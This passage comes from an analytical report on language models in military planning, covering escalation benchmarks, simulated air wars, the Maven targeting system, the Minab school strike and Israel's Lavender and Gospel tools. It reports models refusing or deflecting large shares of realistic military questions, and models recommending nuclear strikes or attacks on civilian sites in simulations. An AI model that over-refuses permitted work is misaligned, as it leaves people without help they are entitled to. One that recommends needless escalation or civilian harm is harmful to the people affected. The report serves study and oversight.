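The same model also often changed its answer when asked again. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers; DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 42 percent. Two headquarters could therefore ask the same model the same question, and one could be advised to take a nuclear option and the other a non-nuclear one.

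Variation between runs matters for independent judgement because an officer usually sees only one answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs of a question. An officer who asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing that recommendation. After five separate runs, the chance is still 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. To learn whether the model gives a recommendation consistently or only occasionally, the officer would have to run the question many times, which takes time and an interface that allows it.

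### Which country the model is advising

The country in the prompt affected the nuclear rate more than the choice of model did. In otherwise identical scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found that the eight models' average rate was 31 percent when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States.

An earlier benchmark from several of the same researchers had suggested the opposite. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by putting different countries into 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. When given two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern was much the same when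 the analysis included only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

The two results need not conflict, since one concerns force in general and the other nuclear threats, and the models had changed in between. Some of the variation may also be sound advice. A country with a policy of early nuclear use should perhaps get a different recommendation from one that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In a sample of the 2026 answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. For that reason, they do not call the differences bias. But a staff that used one model both to advise its own side and to play the enemy could end up with an enemy more inclined to use nuclear weapons without having chosen that.

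In the 2025 benchmark, the differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more readily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same maker and generation as the 8B, was about as escalatory as Claude. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed escalatory when given two options, but when the researchers added a threat as a third option, it mostly chose that. Whoever writes the options can therefore change how escalatory a model appears without changing the model itself.

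CSIS produced both benchmarks with Scale AI, which also sells language models for defence planning. The 2025 paper recommends that governments evaluate and fine-tune models before using them, and Scale could be paid to do that work.

### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 air conflicts to see which targets models chose when each decision affected the next, unlike in a single benchmark question. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, whose makers all had contracts with the Pentagon. Each simulation had six invented nations, all run by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. After each turn, a separate prompt summarised the consequences and started the next. Each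 model ran 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East and the rest of the scenario unchanged.

Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian and dual-use sites. An attack on a purely civilian site, such as a hospital, appears to break the rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. An attack on a dual-use site, such as a power station or a port, may be lawful but needs a careful judgement about civilian harm. To measure moral harm, he gave each of these targets a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential city as 221. He then averaged these numbers over the strikes a model chose, and recorded the worst strike in each simulation. To measure regional bias, he compared the scores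 across the three settings.

| Measure in Drinkall's simulations | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian sites, per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Strikes on dual-use sites, per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
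| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to attack a civilian site at least once. The number of such attacks differed significantly only between Llama and Gemini, and the three models did not differ significantly in their attacks on dual-use sites. Region had little effect. The main exception was that Gemini and Llama struck dual-use sites more often in some regions than in others. Gemini, for example, struck them 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. For all three models, the expected harm per strike rose as the conflict went on.

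Six nations taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns could take at most 252 actions. Civilian strikes made up about 1.4 percent of Llama's actions if it took all 252, and a larger share if it took fewer. A staff would probably catch an open suggestion to attack a hospital. Dual-use strikes were several times as common and are harder to review because some would be lawful.

The set-up may also have made the models more violent than they would be as advisers. Half the options were strikes, as Drinkall acknowledges. Copies of one model also ran all six nations, so an aggressive model was always responding to aggression from its own copies.

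### Deadlines in Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

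Each model filled 14 seats, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of them, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. With so few games, chance could easily account for these differences. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

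A much bigger difference appeared within one model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons for one of the six sides it played in open-ended games, but for all eight sides it played in games with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one. GPT-5.2's opponents also differed, since it faced Gemini once without a deadline and five times with one. Still, commanders in a crisis nearly always have deadlines, and a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it unusually restrained.

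### Requests that models refuse

A model can also affect a decision by refusing to help with it. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written to be realistic and common but also likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models and benefits if customers think ordinary ones refuse too much. The company has released one of its three question sets, but not the one the veterans wrote.

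DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest questions, at 25.8 percent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, at 98.2 percent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 percent and gave a blank response to another 12.8 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60.3 percent, and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent. The maker again explains only part of the variation, since xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent with its reasoning mode off and 83.3 percent with it on.

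These rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary staff work, because the veterans looked for questions that models would refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military rules on subjects such as engagement criteria and the handling of detainees, reports no refusal rate above 1.7 percent. GPT-5 Mini averaged 94.3 percent accuracy on that benchmark, so it can have refused very few of the questions, yet it refused 94.7 percent of EdgeRunner's. A supplier and a critic could therefore each quote a true figure for the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fit for military use.

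FitzGerald and colleagues also counted deflections, in which a model gives a vague answer or changes the subject. MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3 percent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus 12.8 percent. An officer who doesn't know the subject well may mistake a deflection for a complete answer, whereas an outright refusal at least makes it clear that something is missing.

### Training, instructions and fine-tuning

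Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can affect the model's advice. First, the model learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text and picks up associations from what people have written about countries, wars and weapons. Then people or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. The rating rules contain the developer's judgements about what is helpful, what is too dangerous and when to refuse.

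A military or a contractor can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller collection, such as military doctrine. Finally, the operator can write system instructions, which the model receives before each request and which set its role, goals and limits. An operator can rewrite these in minutes, while retraining takes data, computing power and access to the model's internal settings. Some suppliers also run a separate filter that blocks answers, and FitzGerald and colleagues think such a filter probably caused the blanks.

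The effect of instructions is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can keep the model and change the text. Chupilkin added a sentence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed the language. He asked nine models to advise a country on whether to launch a nuclear strike against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was certain to win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of 30 runs of this version when the prompt was in English, and never when it was in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent told the model to reason in English, and was 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese.

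Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings in the original training text gave the model different associations in that language, but he could not inspect the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language, so the language of the text cannot be the only cause.

EdgeRunner made its EdgeRunner 20B model by fine-tuning OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b for military work. In the EdgeRunner study, the original refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions and the military version refused 96.7 percent. In this case, military training barely changed the refusal rate inherited from OpenAI's model, but one pair of models isn't enough to show how often this happens.

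None of the experiments can separate the effects of the original training text from those of the later ratings, because the models' makers disclose too little about either stage of training. The prompt's wording cannot explain why the models differ, since all the models in a test receive the same prompt. To separate the two stages, researchers would need to test the same model before and after the developer applied the ratings. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 complicate the comparison further, since a model's size may matter as much as anyone's intentions. These tests also would not find behaviour that somebody had planted to appear only under a chosen condition.

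### Does procurement select values?

Drinkall concludes that when a military chooses a model, it is in effect choosing a legal and moral risk profile. The evidence on escalation supports him. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of 28 pairs of models differed significantly, so swapping one model for another would change the advice a staff receives, even though each model's answers also vary from run to run.

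But a profile is harder to buy than this suggests, because the same model can behave differently from one test to another. GPT-5.2 appears in four of the tests. It refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers in the nuclear benchmark, held back in most of Payne's open-ended games, and recommended a launch in every English run of Touchent's game. A ministry could call it too timid or too aggressive, depending on which paper it had read. The ministry would be buying a set of tendencies less steady than the word "values" suggests, and it will not know most of them unless it tests the model on its own tasks.

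One objection is that a model playing a role is not giving advice. Touchent presented his decision as a board game because several models refused the direct question, and told the adviser that its leaders expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, so a model that recommended one may just have been playing the game well. Payne gave the models national leaders' personalities to act out. This objection applies less to the nuclear benchmark, whose models recommended actions to a state, but they had to choose from fixed menus. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control therefore came from the lack of that option.

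Critics can also point out that wording easily changes the results. Chupilkin's single sentence lowered the average rating by 13 points and took one of the more warlike models almost to zero, so a ranking made under one wording may not hold under another. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike moved a model's rate by at most 8 points, while the highest and lowest models differed by 15. Sensitivity to wording makes any single ranking less reliable, but it does not remove outside influence, because a contractor who writes the system instructions can also affect the advice through wording that the commander may never see.

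Human players escalate in war games too. Drinkall cites Emery (2021), who suggests that abstract, computer-assisted games make people more willing to use nuclear weapons because they hide the human consequences. If so, some of the aggression comes from the format. The most relevant comparison is by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who put models and national security experts through the same simulated US–China crisis. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive. Neither the nuclear benchmark nor Drinkall's simulations had human players, so they cannot show whether a model is worse than the staff officer it would assist. The claim about procurement depends only on models differing from one another, which these studies can show.

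The results also go out of date quickly. Drinkall tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old models, and the nuclear benchmark of August 2026 tested GPT-5.2, although Chupilkin was using GPT-5.6 that month. Newer models still differ on escalation, but the rankings have changed. A Llama and a Qwen model were the most escalatory in 2025, and GLM and DeepSeek were in 2026. An old result can still matter to a military that keeps using one fixed version on a classified network after its maker has released newer ones. That military would need a test of its own version with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the plain models they tested.

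## Maven: one targeting system, many suppliers

The Maven Smart System combines a language model with image recognition, maps, intelligence records and tools for ordering a strike. Several organisations supply these parts, and the suppliers have changed over time.

### From Google to Palantir

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, after its drones had spent years recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!, and the protest led the company to withdraw in 2018. The Pentagon went ahead, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner soon afterwards. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon and the image recognition company Clarifai among the later suppliers.

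In February 2024, an official of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The strikes hit more than 85 targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

Toh and Mullins point out that public money paid for the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

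### Who decides at each layer

| Layer | Who makes the main choices | What public accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and intelligence data | Military and intelligence agencies | The full list of sources, and what the software does when two of them conflict |
| Labels on training images | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took charge of the vision work in 2022, and its contractors | The labelling rules |
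| Image recognition models | The NGA and commercial suppliers | Current error rates by terrain, and the decision thresholds |
| Data structure and interface | Palantir | The rule that ranks strike options |
| Language model | Anthropic, through Palantir's software | The version, its instructions and the requests it refuses |
| Hosting | The government, which sets security requirements, and the hosting companies | Which company runs the servers for each command |
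| Rules and approvals | The Pentagon and commanders | How much review each target receives |

An invented example shows how these choices combine. A drone films a truck with a long tube on its back at the edge of a desert town. The military chose to fly the drone there and feed its video into Maven. A vision model draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it a missile launcher, because the truck resembles pictures that people labeled that way for training. An analyst can accept or correct the label. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since a 2024 assessment, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

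Once the analyst accepts the label, the truck becomes a record in Palantir's software. The design of that record determines whether a later reader sees, for instance, when somebody last checked it. The analyst then asks the language model what the truck has been doing all week. CSIS, citing Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, reports that such a model can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. If the truck has stopped three times near a clinic, the model might describe a crew hiding among civilians or a delivery of water pipes. Anthropic's training and Palantir's instructions could both affect which explanation it gives.

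Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft that could strike the truck, and officers then apply the military's own rules and approve or reject the strike. The NGA now puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, so the approving officer may know that AI contributed to the file. But the officer could not tell from the notice alone whether the weak point was the label, the record or the interpretation.

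Small error rates add up along such a chain. Suppose the label, the record, the interpretation and the estimate of civilian damage are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All four would then be right for about 81 percent of targets (0.95⁴). Each supplier could truthfully report an error rate of 5 percent, yet nearly one file in five would contain a mistake for the approving officer to catch.

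### Speed and scale in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign began with more than 1,000 targets on the first day and settled at 300 to 500 a day within three weeks, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). Vision of Humanity reports that Centcom had counted more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. That is an average of more than 300 a day.

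RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. In the same statement, he said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. An anonymous NGA official cited by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, a job that took ten hours would take 12 minutes.

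These claims come from officials with a stake in the system, and they concern speed rather than accuracy. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how, and how much, US forces were using Maven and other AI tools.

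Even less is public about the language model's role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said the Pentagon could not simply switch to another model because it had relied on a single AI vendor, and any replacement would need a lot of work before it ran on classified systems.

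Cooper's statement about human decisions is consistent with Pentagon policy, which requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026). But Defense One argues that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate each step. CSIS argues instead that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The most detailed public evidence on this disagreement concerns a strike on the first day of the war.

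### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished. Iranian state media put the number of dead at 168, and nobody has established a final figure. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that American forces were likely responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence, as Just Security reports.

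The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website.

In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the database kept listing the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

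Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's full, unpublished investigation told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such target lists, but Maven did much of the work in several minutes. The officials described smaller failures that added up: old data, a compressed schedule, too much reliance on Maven's AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the teams that assess civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these teams reviewed the site.

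Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. If this is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The West Point experiment did not cover this kind of error.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

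The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account of the warnings. It reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were part of what the article calls the Pentagon's target-development platform. If that platform was Maven, people overrode its warnings, but if it was another system, the warnings may never have reached the staff working in Maven.

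A UN fact-finding mission published its findings in September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It also said that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The US State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission's conclusions concern what the United States had a duty to check and don't establish which step in the process failed.

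In the first weeks, much of the public argument was about whether AI had chosen the school, and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon this on 12 March. A few days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target lists. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. No published finding shows that Claude processed the Minab record. Later accounts from inside the investigation implicate AI as a tool that people relied on too much, after the wrong classification was already in the database.

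### What would show where the failure lay

| Main failure | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Data | The database listed a naval facility, with no warning attached, and the 2019 note never reached the targeting staff |
| Software | Maven had received newer information, or the date of the old information, and did not display it |
| People | A warning or an old date was on the screen, and somebody approved the target without checking |
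| Division of duties | The contract left the checking to the military, while training or habit led staff to rely on Maven for it |

More than one of these could be true. To find out, investigators would need the database's edit history, Maven's logs for that week, the record of who approved the site and when, and the contract. They would also need to know whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that this is still unclear.

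Investigators could settle part of the question by running the Minab record again through the version of Maven that Centcom used in February, first as it stood and then with the analyst's 2019 note attached. If Maven still recommended the site as a target with the note attached, and gave no warning, connecting the two databases would not have been enough to prevent the error. Investigators could then try the current version. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If the new function flagged the old record, that would suggest that a missing safeguard had contributed to the disaster, even though the software had worked as designed. The test is possible only if somebody kept the February version and its logs.

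On the evidence so far, the wrong classification began as a data failure, and people then missed several chances to correct it. Palantir may be right about its contractual duties, but its denial does not address the officials' point that staff expected a check that nobody had provided.

Checking every site would have been feasible. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each site with recent images, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would need longer, but analysts could have done at least some of this work in the time Maven saved on preparing the lists.

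Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

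### An ally's copy of the system

NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025, as Chatham House notes. An allied commander who uses it depends on Palantir for the platform and on the US government to release any American intelligence used in it.

Maven includes a tool for releasing products to foreign partners, called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. CSIS describes it as a portal that tracks the sharing rules, processes requests and automatically sends approved products to partner networks. Its policy library runs on a language model. Release decisions are notoriously slow, so allies could gain a lot from this tool. But an allied officer who doesn't receive a file may not know that it exists, or whether it was held back by an official or because of how the software interpreted the policy.

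If the United States had shared its target list with an allied staff before the Minab strike, the allies would have received a record of a naval facility. They would not have received the analyst's 2019 note, because it was not linked even to the American target database. To find the mistake, they would have needed their own source, such as recent commercial satellite images or someone to find the school's website. Either would cost far less than building a rival to Maven.

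Neither CSIS nor Chatham House says who sets the thresholds in NATO's version, which language model it uses, or whether NATO can keep an old version running after an update. An ally would need good answers to all three questions before it relied on the system in a crisis where its judgement might differ from Washington's.

### Why commands want it, and what they depend on

The case for adopting Maven is strong. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that one system now covers everything from identifying a target to acting on it. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Armed forces also can't hire enough people to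 review satellite images by hand. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

A shared picture can also prevent mistakes. A current map of friendly forces, if accurate, might have saved the Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down in 2003.

A command that refused Maven would have few alternatives. Toh and Mullins describe how the US government outsourced the development of military technology over several decades and lost much of its own ability to develop it. They argue that, because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild that capacity, starting with the data.

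The Minab strike supports their emphasis on data, but it also shows a limit of public ownership. The outdated database belonged to the government, and Maven would still have received the wrong record from it even if the Pentagon had written all the software itself.

Palantir has more influence than its contract suggests. It employs several former senior military officials, some of whom have high-level security clearances and keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters. This gives the staff quick help but makes the system harder to run without the company.

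Palantir's technical choices could matter in the new checking function, for example how old evidence must be before the software flags it. The images behind the Minab target were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, so a ten-year limit would not have flagged them. A one-year limit might flag so many sites that hurried staff would start to dismiss the warnings. Public accounts do not include the function's limit, if it has one, or whether a commander can change it.

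The Pentagon has recognised the risk of relying on one language model. Michael said the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model, and it has since reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to use their models on classified networks. Palantir says its software can work with many models. But a command that changed the model inside Maven would still depend on Palantir for the platform.

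## Suppliers who can cut off a service: Israel and Ukraine

An armed force can avoid depending on a company like Palantir by writing its own targeting software. Israel's army reportedly wrote the two best-known systems of the war in Gaza: Lavender, which scores people, and the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack. If the officers who used them exercised little independent judgement, an outside designer is unlikely to be the main reason.

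### Lavender's scores

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a machine learning tool that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israeli officers reportedly set the decision threshold themselves. Some of the technical detail comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

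The method in the presentation is called positive unlabelled learning. Developers start with people whom the army already suspects of being militants, and the program looks for what they have in common in surveillance data. It then searches the rest of the population for the same features. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit, gives examples of such features for a very similar "target machine", including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Families who have fled their homes in a war also change phones or addresses repeatedly. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot tell from those data alone how often the program flags a civilian.

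The list of known militants also depends on a value judgement about who counts as a militant. Human Rights Watch points out that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It does not know whether Lavender's developers used a similarly broad definition. If they did, the tool would look for people who resemble members of such groups, whatever threshold an officer chose.

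### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published intelligence officers' accounts of how the army used Lavender. The system marked up to 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham. The other figures come from the article, which the AI Incident Database has archived. The Israeli military (IDF) disputed the account in a reply to The Guardian.

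| Subject | Intelligence officers' account | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marks people as targets | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | No figure |
| Errors | About 10 percent | No figure |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition |
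| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 to 20 for a junior militant, more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess each strike and reject any with excessive expected harm |

Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge them unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

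The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what people did. A rule requiring analysts to check is not evidence that they did so. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The army replied that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to accept as it stands, because Unit 8200's own head of AI had presented such a tool 14 months before the article. The army may have stopped using it or may define "predict" narrowly. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a scoring tool existed, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent depend on anonymous sources.

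If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of those mistakes. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each would take 20 people about 39 working days. Membership of an armed group doesn't usually change by the hour, as a militant's location does, so the army could have checked membership before any strike became urgent.

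Identification errors also affect what limit on civilian deaths is justified. A commander who accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant has judged that the militant's death is worth that many. If the target is not a militant, those 15 people die for no military gain. A limit that assumes every target is correct is therefore too high for a list on which one name in ten is wrong.

### Who set the limits for the Gospel

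A lack of information was less of a problem with the Gospel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, says the system can generate targets almost automatically. According to several of them, the army had files on most potential targets in Gaza, with an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. In one case, commanders knowingly approved the deaths of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill one senior Hamas commander.

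The Israeli military said the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). About ten weeks into the war, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. A tool that produces better targets could reduce the harm from each strike but increase the total harm by making many more strikes possible.

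According to +972's sources, senior officers relaxed the limits on civilian harm after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. This did not require any supplier to change its software. Israel's army seems to have held most of the controls that Wei and Shu count as decision sovereignty, including the threshold and final approval, but an officer with 20 seconds for each name had almost no independent judgement. More time and a stricter rule, both of which the army could have provided, might have helped that officer, but removing the outside designer would not have.

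### Foreign companies underneath

The Israeli army's systems still relied on outside companies' products. The Associated Press, as cited by Fortune, reported that the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. The army's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the October 2023 attack.

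Transcription and translation can affect a target file before anyone scores it. If a translation model turns a joke in a phone call into a threat, an in-house system receives text that reads as a threat. The company that built the model would have influenced the result without knowing the file existed, and an officer who does not speak Arabic would have trouble noticing the error.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published a joint investigation into a much larger arrangement. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) summarises the allegations, which came from leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli military intelligence. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Nadella agreed to give Unit 8200 a separate area within Azure for sensitive work. From 2022, the unit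 used it to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025, it held about 11,500 terabytes, mostly in the Netherlands and partly in Ireland. (The often-quoted 200 million hours of audio is a conversion from that volume, not a count of recordings.)

Sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to inform air strikes and detentions and to blackmail people. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* adds that Microsoft employees worked closely with the Israeli side on the system's security, some daily. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella that the unit planned to store civilians' calls.

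### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated its work for Israel's defence ministry that year. In May 2025 it reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

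After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

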